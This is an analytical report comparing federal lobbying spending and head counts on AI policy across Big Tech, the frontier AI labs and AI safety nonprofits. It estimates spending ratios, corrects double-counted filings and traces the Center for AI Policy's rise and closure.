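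| Millions of dollars | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the third quarter of 2025, Meta, Amazon and Google together spent about seven times as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. By the second quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to a little over four. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia's $1.25 million, while OpenAI spent slightly less than Nvidia.

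Issue One counted $41.8 million spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026, about 10% more than the same organisations spent in the first half of 2025. This total covers eleven companies and their leading trade associations, so it is not directly comparable with the $71 million for eight companies. The article's subtitle says the $41.8 million was spent from April to June, but that must be a mistake, because Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already put the first quarter at $20 million.

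POGO reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. It put their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it spent in 2026.

The growth is real, but POGO's dollar amounts look too high. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but their own reports total $4.4 million. POGO's figures also imply about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, when the companies reported $3.8 million. POGO probably added outside firms' fees to company expenses that already included them. According to a headline on the Albanian news site 24 Orë, the three companies spent nearly $6 million in the third quarter, a record for each. If that is right, their spending rose by about a third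 in one quarter, more than the 23% POGO reported.

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most on lobbying of any Big Tech company, at $5.9 million. On these figures, three of the best-known AI companies together now spend about as much as Meta.

### What the companies lobbied on

AI appears in all the big companies' reports, usually alongside many other subjects. In 2025 Amazon lobbied on satellite communications, music licensing, taxes, fraud and telehealth. Google's subjects included online advertising and piracy, and Apple's included patents and bills about app stores. Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 covered AI in education as well as tax, digital trade, software patents and cloud computing.

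Meta's reports deserve the closest reading because its total is the largest. Quiver Quantitative (2025), a data company, copied the text of a Meta report for the second quarter of 2025. The opening subjects include encryption, election integrity, terrorism, political advertising, digital services taxes and free trade agreements. Meta has also lobbied on AI regulation and chip exports, but one of its hardest fights in Congress has been over children's safety online. Issue One accuses the company of trying to insert legal immunity from child-safety claims into the Kids Online Safety Act. Whatever Meta spent on that fight is included in its $26.29 million total, though the fight has little to do with whether an advanced AI system might cause a catastrophe.

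The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD have narrower interests. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia lobbied on semiconductor trade and export controls, along with energy, quantum computing and research funding. AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act, foreign investment and the law that subsidises American chip factories. Much of this is AI policy, since these chips train and run AI models, but it concerns who may buy the chips more than how safe the models are.

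Andreessen Horowitz reported its AI lobbying together with its lobbying on digital assets and financial technology. It also mentioned tax, open-source AI and the annual defence bill in its report for the same quarter. The firm invests in cryptocurrency companies as well as AI start-ups, so even its $1.3 million should not all count as AI lobbying.

The labs' spending is easier to classify, although OpenAI's reports contain little detail. Its report for the fourth quarter of 2025, for $890,000, lists no bills and describes the work in a few broad terms: artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Labor departments.

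Anthropic's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2025 lists the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers first, and several executive orders, including one against "woke AI". Anthropic's lobbyists also worked on export controls, AI safety and governance, and permits for data centres. These issues include safety as well as the needs of a company that buys a lot of computing power.

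By early 2026 Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military may do with the company's models. Its report for the first quarter lists Defence Department procurement and "acceptable use policy", which was at the centre of that dispute. It also lists health care, the effects of AI on jobs, users' wellbeing and a children's online safety bill. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company and its models went offline, which gave it another urgent reason to lobby.

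In *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought that Anthropic's money was concentrated on export controls and safety standards, and OpenAI's on copyright, energy and infrastructure. He described them as companies with different exposure, spending to reduce different risks.

Anthropic's lobbying seems hard to credit to the safety side. Some of the $3.13 million it reported for 2025 probably supported rules that safety groups wanted, and some served ordinary commercial needs, but its filings don't show how much went to each.

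## How much have AI safety groups reported?

AI safety groups probably reported between $1.1 million and $1.4 million of federal lobbying in 2025. Including two groups with wider aims, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would roughly double that total. Both figures are estimates because most of these groups are new, some have no lobbyists of their own, and the websites that total their filings often count the same money twice.

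### Which groups count

The narrow total covers nonprofits that lobby Congress mainly to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI. They usually state this aim in their own descriptions. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) registered to support laws that mitigate "catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*. In a report filed in April 2026, the AI Policy Network referred to "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence".

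Other cases are less clear. The American Security Fund's lobbying firm describes the fund as an advocate for AI safety and biosecurity, but the fund also lobbies on the Kids Online Safety Act. The Alliance for Secure AI Action has lobbied on chip exports and on a bill about AI and jobs. The narrow total includes both groups because they focus mainly on advanced AI. Removing them would reduce the total by only about a tenth.

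Encode is not included here. Its registration describes its purpose as "commonsense, bipartisan artificial intelligence policy", and its two lobbyists reported work on a wide range of subjects in the second quarter of 2025. Two of these concern severe risks: a military research programme on AI reliability and rules about weapons of mass destruction in defence purchasing. The lobbyists also reported work on federal preemption of state AI laws and on the Take It Down Act, which deals with sexual images posted online.

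ARI wants to be the main source of AI policy advice in Washington, and it works on present-day harms as well as catastrophic ones. Legis1 places it between the industry and the groups that warn of existential risk. Like ARI, the Center for Humane Technology, which first became known for criticising social media, would count as an AI safety group only under a broad definition.

### What the groups reported

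The estimates for 2025 extend the known quarters to the rest of the year in which each group was active.

| Group | Registered from | Reported amounts | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | September 2023 | In-house: about $420,000 in 2025, unconfirmed | $0.42 million |
| AI Policy Network | April 2025 | In-house: $264,000 to September 2025, which should include its outside firm's fees | $0.40 million |
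| Future of Life Institute | Uses outside firms | Outside: about $450,000 to March 2026 | up to $0.36 million |
| Center for AI Policy | December 2023 | In-house: $151,756 in January–June 2025 | $0.15 million |
| American Security Fund | September 2023 | Outside: $30,000 in the third quarter of 2025 | $0.12 million |
| ControlAI | By early 2024 | Outside: $20,000 in the first quarter of 2024 | not estimated |
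| Alliance for Secure AI Action | October 2025 | In-house: first report covers the last quarter of 2025 | not estimated |
| **Narrow total** | | | **$1.1–1.4 million** |
| Encode | March 2025 | In-house: $50,000 in the second quarter of 2025 | $0.15 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 2024 | In-house: $1.83 million or $2.81 million since April 2024, which should include $980,000 in outside fees | $1.0–1.6 million |
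| **Wide total** | | | **$2.3–3.2 million** |

The largest and least certain figure in the narrow total is the unconfirmed $420,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Without it, the total falls to between $0.7 million and $1.0 million.

The AI Policy Network's row is an example of how double counting inflates these groups' totals. Legis1 reports that the network spent $349,000 in the first nine months of 2025, which is the sum of $264,000 of in-house expenses and $85,000 in fees to the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol. The in-house expenses should already include Skyline's fees, so the right figure is $264,000.

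Three lobbyists also appear in both sets of reports. Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists former congressman Chris Stewart, Clay White and Liam Anderson as Skyline's lobbyists for the network, and the network's own report includes them too. The Congress.wiki page puts Skyline's fees at $130,000 across four filings, the latest for the final quarter of 2025.

Legis1 probably also counted outside firms' fees twice for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), where the error would be much larger. It puts ARI's spending since April 2024 at $2.81 million and lists three outside firms that earned $980,000 in total, including $600,000 for Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. If the $2.81 million includes those fees twice, ARI's own reports total $1.83 million, an average of about $260,000 a quarter through the end of 2025. If it doesn't, the average is about $400,000. ARI reported $230,000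 for the third quarter of 2024, which is closer to the lower average, though the higher one is possible if ARI grew quickly.

Legis1's comparisons with other organisations can also be misleading. Its article on the AI Policy Network states that Anthropic spent $90,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, but Anthropic reported about $1 million for that quarter. The smaller figure is probably one outside firm's fee, and using it makes it look as if the network outspent one of the leading AI labs.

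The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, has no such overlap because its lobbying appears only in an outside firm's reports. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* attributes all of the roughly $450,000 to the law firm Dentons and shows reports for at least five quarters. The institute spent about $360,000 in 2025 if those five quarters account for all the money, or less if Dentons began earlier. The lower end of the narrow total leaves the institute out, so the true total is probably nearer the upper end.

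Allegiance Strategies (2025), a lobbying firm that assigns one lobbyist to the American Security Fund, reported $30,000 in income from the fund for the third quarter of 2025. It reported the same amount for the second quarter of 2026 (Allegiance Strategies, 2026), which suggests a flat fee of $120,000 a year.

ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI Action would probably add only a little to the total. The Alliance named three lobbyists in its first report, including a former aide to Senators Mark Warner and Michael Bennet, but it was registered for only the last nine weeks of 2025.

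### Late arrivals and missing reports

Most of these organisations did not file before late 2023. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the American Security Fund registered within a day of each other in September 2023, the month of Schumer's first AI forum, and CAIP followed in December. Together, the three probably reported less than $250,000 for that year.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund formed in July 2023 and had two employees that year. Its expenses for 2023 totaled $139,139, according to Cause IQ, a site that compiles nonprofits' tax returns. The amount it reported for lobbying that year should be no higher than that total.

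In 2024, CAIP, the American Security Fund and ControlAI together reported spending at least $0.4 million on lobbying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also lobbied that year. Even if it spent as much as the unconfirmed figure for 2025, the four groups would have reported less than $1 million. ARI began lobbying that spring and would have added about $0.7 million by December if it kept spending at the rate in its third-quarter report.

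Encode, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance registered only in 2025, but people connected with them may have spoken to Congress earlier. According to a former CAIP employee, the AI Policy Network had lobbied since early 2024, more than a year before its registration took effect. It may have stayed below the legal thresholds for registering, or worked through another organisation.

Federal lobbying reports do not have to include some advocacy, such as the Secure AI Project's work in state legislatures. PauseAI US, which wants a treaty banning the development of superhuman AI, trains members of the public to visit their representatives. It counts more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers. Unpaid volunteers who attend such meetings do not count as lobbyists.

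### The rise and closure of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP lasted about two years. It asked for more than most safety groups and described the danger more bluntly. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors, hardware security requirements, changes to liability law and emergency powers for the government. Its staff knew this was ambitious, so each year they also published a shorter list of things Congress might pass. In 2025 that list covered whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and government planning for frontier models.

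Legis1 names three CAIP lobbyists in the second quarter of 2025: Brian Waldrip, who had worked in the House for more than 16 years; Kate Forscey, who had advised Representative Anna Eshoo on technology; and Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director. Legis1 describes the operation as entirely in-house, but ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists an outside team for what appears to be the same group. That team included a former chief of staff to two Republican congressmen and filed reports for two quarters before the arrangement ended.

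CAIP's spending was steady and low. According to Legis1, it reported $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 in the second. Its total spending is unclear because Legis1's figures conflict. One article gives $483,720 for all nine of CAIP's reports since December 2023, but $531,720 for eight of Forscey's reports. Another gives $531,720 since the start of 2024. Legis1 may have counted an amended report twice.

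The lower total is more plausible. Subtracting the two quarters of 2025 from it leaves $331,964 for all earlier periods. Subtracting an unconfirmed figure of $281,964 for 2024 leaves exactly $50,000 for the end of 2023, and we would expect a round remainder like this if the 2024 figure were right.

By its own count, CAIP's staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional staffers, or about $1,200 of reported lobbying spending per meeting. They also ran eight briefings, on subjects from education to cybersecurity, that reached more than 150 staffers. At one event, safety researchers demonstrated risky AI behaviour to an audience that included Representative Bill Foster.

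It is much harder to tell what the meetings achieved. CAIP's staff credited themselves with edits to three draft bills, including one that gave a safety office wider powers and another that made safety officials financially independent. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of one, on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed, later questioned AI executives about their security promises in words that resembled CAIP's candidate survey.

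All of this comes from CAIP's side. Congress has not passed a licensing law, and a former employee who defended the work conceded that nobody really knows what effect it had.

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, had supported it several times. Open Philanthropy and the other big grantmakers did not fund it. As far as the former employee knew, every funder that turned CAIP down had at least briefly considered it.

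People familiar with those decisions mostly blamed CAIP itself, saying it had hired too quickly, put people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. A donor could reasonably have declined to fund CAIP for these reasons alone.

CAIP's defenders thought donors also set too high a standard for lobbying. Grantmakers worried that a clumsy group could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, help pass a bad law that Congress would never repeal, or use up the little time staffers had for the subject. The last worry seems the weakest, because Foster went to other AI safety events after CAIP's, so one group's meeting may make it easier for the next group to get one.

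Research is safer to fund because a failed project usually wastes money without doing harm. It is also easier to fund, since many foundations and corporate matching programmes cannot give to 501(c)(4) groups. Still, Open Philanthropy had recommended a significant grant to ARI, so it was willing to pay for advocacy in Washington. Its decision on CAIP looks more like a judgement of that group or its approach than a refusal to support lobbyists.

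The closure changed what safety groups were asking for as well as how much they spent. The former employee could not name another advocacy group still drafting a full regulatory system aimed at catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, was focusing on the security of advanced chips.

The filings showed none of this. Legis1 read CAIP's report for the second quarter of 2025 as a sign of "sustained engagement", but the group had shut down by the end of the year.

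### Lobbying as a share of the budget

Reported lobbying is only part of what these organisations spend, and often the smaller part. ARI is the best example, although its budget has to be pieced together. It appears to have a sister charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation, which researches AI policy. According to Siviq, a site that summarises nonprofits' tax returns, the charity had income of $4.63 million and expenses of $954,332 in 2024.

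ARI's lobbying from April to December 2024 cost about $690,000, if its third-quarter report was typical. On that estimate, lobbying made up at most 42% of what the two organisations spent that year, and the real share was lower because ARI had other costs. The lobbying cost was equal to about 15% of the charity's income.

A critic who adds up donations would therefore count the whole $4.63 million as money for AI advocacy, even though the charity still had $3.68 million in net assets at the end of the year. None of it would appear in a total based on lobbying reports.

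The Center for AI Safety Action Fund took in $718,870 in 2023, about five times what it spent. These groups used much of the donations from their first years for later work, so a year's donations are a poor guide to that year's lobbying.

### New filings in 2026

The safety groups have hired more lobbyists in 2026. The AI Policy Network named six in its first-quarter report, including former aides to Senators Richard Blumenthal and John Fetterman. They asked Congress to fund research on controlling AI systems and to make the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent by law. They also worked on bills about chip exports, whistleblowers and the evaluation of advanced AI.

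ARI hired a fourth outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, in January. Legis1 interpreted this as ARI choosing technical expertise over political connections, since neither of the firm's two lobbyists had worked in Congress. The firm's registration gives little support for that interpretation, because it describes the business only as consulting and government affairs.

A new registration for the Future of Life Institute took effect on 18 February, apparently with a firm other than Dentons. Legis1 reported that Port Side Strategies registered in August to lobby for Guardrails Action on consumer protection, labour and telecommunications. Given those subjects, Guardrails Action would count towards the wide total at most.

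## How large is the gap?

If a quarter of Big Tech's lobbying concerned AI, four large companies outspent the AI safety groups on the subject by about 15 to one in 2025. Nobody knows whether a quarter is right, and other defensible choices give answers from two to one to more than 60 to one. All of them come from the same formula:

**ratio = (industry's lobbying spending × AI share) ÷ safety groups' lobbying spending**

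Of the three inputs, only the industry's spending is well documented. The safety groups' total is an estimate, and the AI share is an assumption.

### Three ways to calculate the ratio

Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft reported spending $66.64 million on lobbying in 2025. Their 2024 total was about $67 million, assuming Amazon spent roughly the same in both years (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* describes Amazon's 2025 spending as slightly lower). The 2024 figure covers more of Alphabet's subsidiaries, however. Counting the same subsidiaries in 2025 would bring that year's total to about $71 million, so spending did grow somewhat. Including Apple would add perhaps $10 million.

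The narrow estimate of the safety groups' 2025 spending, $1.1 million to $1.4 million, is probably slightly too high because it includes $420,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026) marks that figure as unverifiable and divides it into $310,000 of in-house spending and $110,000 for an outside firm, Michael Best. The sum probably counts the firm's fees twice, so the Fund likely spent about $310,000. This correction lowers the narrow total to between $1.0 million and $1.3 million, and the wide total, which adds Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, to between $2.1 million and $3.1 million.

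The 2024 totals involve more guesswork. The groups in the narrow set probably reported between $0.4 million and $0.8 million, and those in the wide set between $1.1 million and $1.5 million.

The table uses two figures for the AI share: 100%, which is certainly too high for Big Tech, and 25%. An even split of the Microsoft fee that West Front Strategies reported would put the AI share between a sixth and a third, a range that includes 25%. One fee from one company is weak evidence, so 25% is only an example. The last row counts everything OpenAI and Anthropic spent as AI lobbying.

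| Industry dollars per safety-group dollar | 2024, narrow | 2025, narrow | 2024, wide | 2025, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lobbying by the four companies | 84–168 | 51–67 | 45–61 | 21–32 |
| A quarter of that lobbying | 21–42 | 13–17 | 11–15 | 5–8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic only | 3–6 | 5–6 | about 2 | 2–3 |

The gap between safety groups and Big Tech roughly halved between 2024 and 2025 because new safety groups registered while the companies' spending barely changed. The gap with the labs did not shrink, as OpenAI and Anthropic more than doubled their combined spending, from about $2.5 million to $6.1 million.

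The labs have since increased their spending. They spent about $5.8 million in the first half of 2026, so the safety groups would have had to nearly double their own spending to keep the ratio the same. The wider market for AI lobbying is growing too. Lobbying firms took in $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg Law article that Mehlman Consulting reposted. Bloomberg Government's figure for the previous quarter was $37.2 million.

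Selective comparisons of real filings can produce more extreme ratios. Dividing Bloomberg Government's $130 million for 2025 by the narrow total gives at least 100 to one, but the $130 million includes fees paid by the AI developers' opponents. OpenAI's $2.99 million alone is about equal to the top of the wide estimate, so a critic could say that the safety lobby spends as much as OpenAI.

### The break-even share

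Nobody can observe what share of the four companies' $66.64 million in lobbying spending went to AI. The two sides' spending on AI would be equal if that share were the safety groups' spending divided by the companies' total. Each $1 million of safety spending corresponds to 1.5% of that total, so $2 million would correspond to 3%.

| Safety groups' total, 2025 | Share of Big Tech's lobbying that would match it |
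|---|---|
| Narrow, $1.0–1.3 million | 1.5–2.0% |
| Wide, $2.1–3.1 million | 3.2–4.7% |

A 2% share is about 48 minutes of a 40-hour week. The companies' lobbyists very probably spent at least that much time on AI in 2025, when Congress was debating a ban on state AI laws and AI appeared in all of the companies' reports. Even a 5% share would be only two hours. Microsoft alone would have matched the narrow total by devoting 11% to 14% of its lobbying to AI, and Meta alone would have matched it with 4% to 5%.

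The Center for AI Policy had every reason to make the industry's number look big, but it did not try to estimate what share of the industry's lobbying concerned AI. In *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, the group put Microsoft's lobbying since the start of 2023 at nearly $20 million and conceded that it was "hard to specify" how much of that concerned AI. The break-even calculation avoids this problem because it requires only a judgement that the share is above a few percent, which seems safe for AI as a whole.

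Lobbying filings don't show how much either side spent on catastrophic risk alone, so they can't support the claim that the industry outspends safety advocates many times over on that subject. Much of the companies' AI lobbying is about data centres, chips, copyright and government contracts, and rules for dangerous models may be a very small part of it. If 20% of Big Tech's lobbying spending concerned AI and a tenth of that concerned such rules, the rules would account for 2% of the spending, about the same amount as the narrow safety total. The safety groups' total would shrink too, because they also lobby on deepfakes and jobs.

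### Where to put Anthropic

Anthropic reported spending $3.13 million on lobbying in 2025, more than twice the narrow total for the safety groups. Whether it is counted with the safety groups or with the technology industry therefore affects the ratio more than any plausible error in the safety groups' filings.

| How to count Anthropic (2025, narrow total) | Labs only | Labs plus a quarter of Big Tech's lobbying | Labs plus all of it |
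|---|---|---|---|
| As industry | 5–6 | 18–23 | 56–73 |
| Left out | 2–3 | 15–20 | 54–70 |
| As pro-regulation | 0.7 | 4–5 | 16–17 |

The pro-regulation side outspent OpenAI by roughly three to two (the 0.7 in the bottom row). In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI spent $1.76 million, more than Anthropic and the narrow safety groups combined.

Anthropic belongs with the industry if lobbying is classified by who pays for it and why. Like other companies that sell AI models, it lobbies for customers, computing power and permits. It launched a health care product in January 2026, while it was adding lobbying firms. It hired three in about two months, including Avenue Solutions, most of whose clients are in health care, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026). Anthropic also belongs to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbied the White House in 2025.

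The best argument for counting Anthropic on the AI safety side is its $20 million gift to Public First Action, which was more than six times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the group as an advocate for "AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight". A company that wanted only light regulation would have had little reason to fund that. The gift is not lobbying, so the ratio excludes it, but it is evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists may be asking for. As of June 2026, Anthropic had not given the group any more.

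Sorting companies by their positions has a practical drawback because positions change. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI has endorsed a state AI safety bill, Illinois's SB 315, and has suggested that it could serve as a model for federal law, along with similar laws in New York and California. Build American AI, the industry network's nonprofit, also endorsed the Illinois bill after it had passed. If endorsing a safety bill made a company "pro-regulation", OpenAI would have to move too, leaving no frontier lab on the industry side of the comparison.

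Anthropic's filings do not separate its safety lobbying from its commercial lobbying, so leaving it out is the most sensible choice when comparing who pays to influence safety rules. It plainly belongs in any total of what AI companies spend in Washington. Counting all of its $3.13 million as pro-regulation is the weakest option, because that credits the safety side with lobbying on chip supply and data centre permits.

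### Counting organisations and lobbyists

Several groups compare the two sides by counting the organisations or people who lobby on AI, and these counts usually make the industry look even bigger than dollar totals do. OpenSecrets counted 158 organisations in 2022, 451 in 2023 and 774 in 2025. It searches lobbying reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Later articles that used OpenSecrets data gave slightly higher counts for 2023, of 458 or 460.

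In *Generative Influence*, a report from the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted lobbyists as well as their clients. They searched House filings for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few other terms, such as "facial recognition".

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, OpenSecrets | 158 | 451 | 648 | 774 |
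| Clients, Tanglis and O’Grady | 304 | 594 | 821 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyists, Tanglis and O’Grady | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,101 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 17% | 24% | 26% |

The longer list of search terms probably explains most of the difference between the first two rows. Public Citizen's own figures changed for the same reason. Its 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, found 2,136 lobbyists for 2023. The newer report found 2,210 after adding data centres to the search.

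Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of them, or 82%. The other 18% include unions, universities and advocacy groups of every kind, not just safety groups. All nine safety groups in the wide total would make up less than 1% of the 1,024 clients.

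All these numbers come from keyword matches, which are a poor measure of effort. A lobbyist who mentions AI once in a year counts as much as one who works on nothing else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most "AI lobbyists" with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, which makes tax software, with 51. Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, had 28, the same number as the American Hospital Association and Walmart, though Walmart presumably cares less about AI policy than Nvidia does.

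Some of the growth must also come from lobbyists mentioning AI more often. About 11% of federal lobbyists already matched Public Citizen's search in 2020, well before ChatGPT, when few people in Washington were working on AI. Mentioning it has since become useful. Mike Hettinger, who runs a small lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government that it gets a quick response on Capitol Hill. The same article lists Jeffries Strategies as earning all its disclosed revenue from clients with AI interests. Those clients are Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber, and the firm's founder was an antitrust counsel in Congress, so they probably also paid him for other work.

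Keyword searches also miss some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a company lobbying on "energy infrastructure" may be asking for help with a data centre, which their search would not find, so they consider their total an undercount. It does undercount lobbying that touches on AI, but it almost certainly overstates the time spent on AI by a wide margin.

### How many advocates are there?

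In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the AI safety side had the equivalent of 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, compared with 202.5 researchers, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people mostly by job title. A "policy analyst" or "fellow" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, people doing technical safety research, and organisations that mainly recruit or raise funds. He also left out his own staff of ten because he thought they would very likely all need jobs in other fields soon.

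The count included people with a wide range of views, as long as they seemed to favour some active governance of AI, so it covers a broader group than the safety organisations that file lobbying reports. Green-Lowe admitted to making "snap" judgements about who qualified. He did not publish the list, though he offered to share it privately with people who had a good reason to see it. Without the list, an outsider could repeat the count but could not easily find mistakes in his.

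Green-Lowe also had an interest in the result. He was arguing that donors should move money from research to advocacy, and in the first post of the same series he warned that his group would close unless it found funding within 30 days. Still, several of his choices worked against his argument. He excluded British research groups with dozens of staff, and he tested what would happen if every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, half as effectively as a professional. That gave about 180 researchers and 65 advocates, still a ratio of nearly three to one.

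Green-Lowe's count of 56 advocates and Public Citizen's count of 3,570 lobbyists are not directly comparable, so the ratio of 64 to one is not a fair measure of the gap. Green-Lowe converted part-time work into full-time jobs, while Public Citizen counted anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once, which makes the gap look larger. Green-Lowe also included press officers and event staff who never lobby, while Public Citizen's figure excludes the companies' press officers, which makes the gap look smaller.

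A break-even calculation works better here too. Green-Lowe's advocates fill the equivalent of 55.75 full-time jobs. Divided among the 5,016 corporate pairings of lobbyist and client, that is 1.1% of a job per pairing, or about 22 hours a year. If corporate lobbyists spent more than that on AI for the average client, companies put more hours into the subject than all the advocates combined. That seems likely, though the margin could be much smaller than 64 to one. Including the 202.5 researchers with the advocates would raise the threshold to about 100 hours, and it is unclear whether corporate lobbyists spent that much.

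### The "299 corporate lobbyists"

Green-Lowe also wrote that Amazon had 126 federal lobbyists in 2024, Alphabet 90, Meta 65 and OpenAI 18, which makes 299. He was answering some safety advocates who hoped to avoid provoking the industry by keeping quiet. He argued that with so many lobbyists in Washington, at least one was bound to notice a serious bill. He acknowledged that most of them would have their jobs even if nobody were campaigning for AI safety, because the companies also lobby on copyright, electricity and privacy.

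A reader objected that the number made the gap look larger than it was. Outside lobbyists have many clients and little personal commitment to any one issue, and firms often register everyone who helps with a project, even when the law doesn't require it. The reader thought the corporate teams working specifically on advanced AI were closer in size to the safety groups, but added that this impression might be out of date.

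Public Citizen's figures provide a rough check on that. Its researchers found that 55 lobbyists reported AI work for Meta in 2025, 48 for Amazon and 45 for Google. The total of 148 is about half of the 281 lobbyists Green-Lowe counted for the three companies a year earlier, though the fraction is approximate because the methods differ. Some of the 148 did very little work on AI. Still, even without the lobbyists who never mentioned AI, the three companies have far more than the safety groups. Reports from six of the nine safety groups, spread over several quarters, name at least 14 lobbyists.

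The reader claimed that in 2024 several lobbyists from one firm represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but did not name the firm or allege a conflict of interest. Akin Gump's public registration for OpenAI took effect on 21 November 2023 and lists four lobbyists, all assigned to "legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence." One of them, Reginald Babin, had been chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, who was leading the Senate's work on AI. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI was also using DLA Piper. But a lobbying firm registers separately for each client, so OpenAI's registration cannot show whether the same people also worked for the Fund, and that part of the claim relies on the reader's account alone.

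It would not be unusual for a lobbying firm to work for both sides. Holland & Knight, for example, has represented both Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and the Center for Humane Technology, a critic of the industry. A head count includes such a firm's lobbyists on both sides.

Green-Lowe replied that he had meant the 299 as a count of "pairs of eyes" and agreed that the number of lobbyists was a poor measure of influence. He would have preferred to compare each side's total spending on lobbyists, advertising, public relations and campaign donations. He did not have those figures for the companies but was confident that the industry had spent far more.

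## What influence money stays out of lobbying reports?

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute set aside up to $8 million for a campaign in favour of AI regulation. That is at least six times what the AI safety groups in the narrow total reported for federal lobbying in 2025, and the LDA does not count the cost of the advertisements as lobbying. The technology industry also has large budgets outside the reports. But the safety groups report so little lobbying that the reports probably leave out a larger share of their spending on influence than of the industry's.

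Lobbying reports omit this money because of how the Act defines a lobbying contact. The Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2002), excludes speeches, articles and anything else distributed to the public through a mass medium. According to the U.S. House of Representatives, research counts only if its authors intended it for use in lobbying contacts when they prepared it. So if a think tank publishes a study for general readers and later gives a copy to a Senate aide, the cost of writing it probably doesn't appear on an LD-2.

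### Horizon's fellows

A congressional fellow works full time in a congressional office while someone outside it pays the salary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows this way. Fellows advise a senator as part of the senator's own staff, so their advice isn't lobbying and their salaries don't appear in lobbying reports.

Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 investigation for Politico, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through the Horizon Institute. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked for the House Science Committee, the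 Senate Commerce Committee, three federal departments, and think tanks including RAND. At least two fellows sat in on Schumer's closed AI forum.

Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, would not say how much it had spent since. By comparison, the five Big Tech companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro (2023) in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

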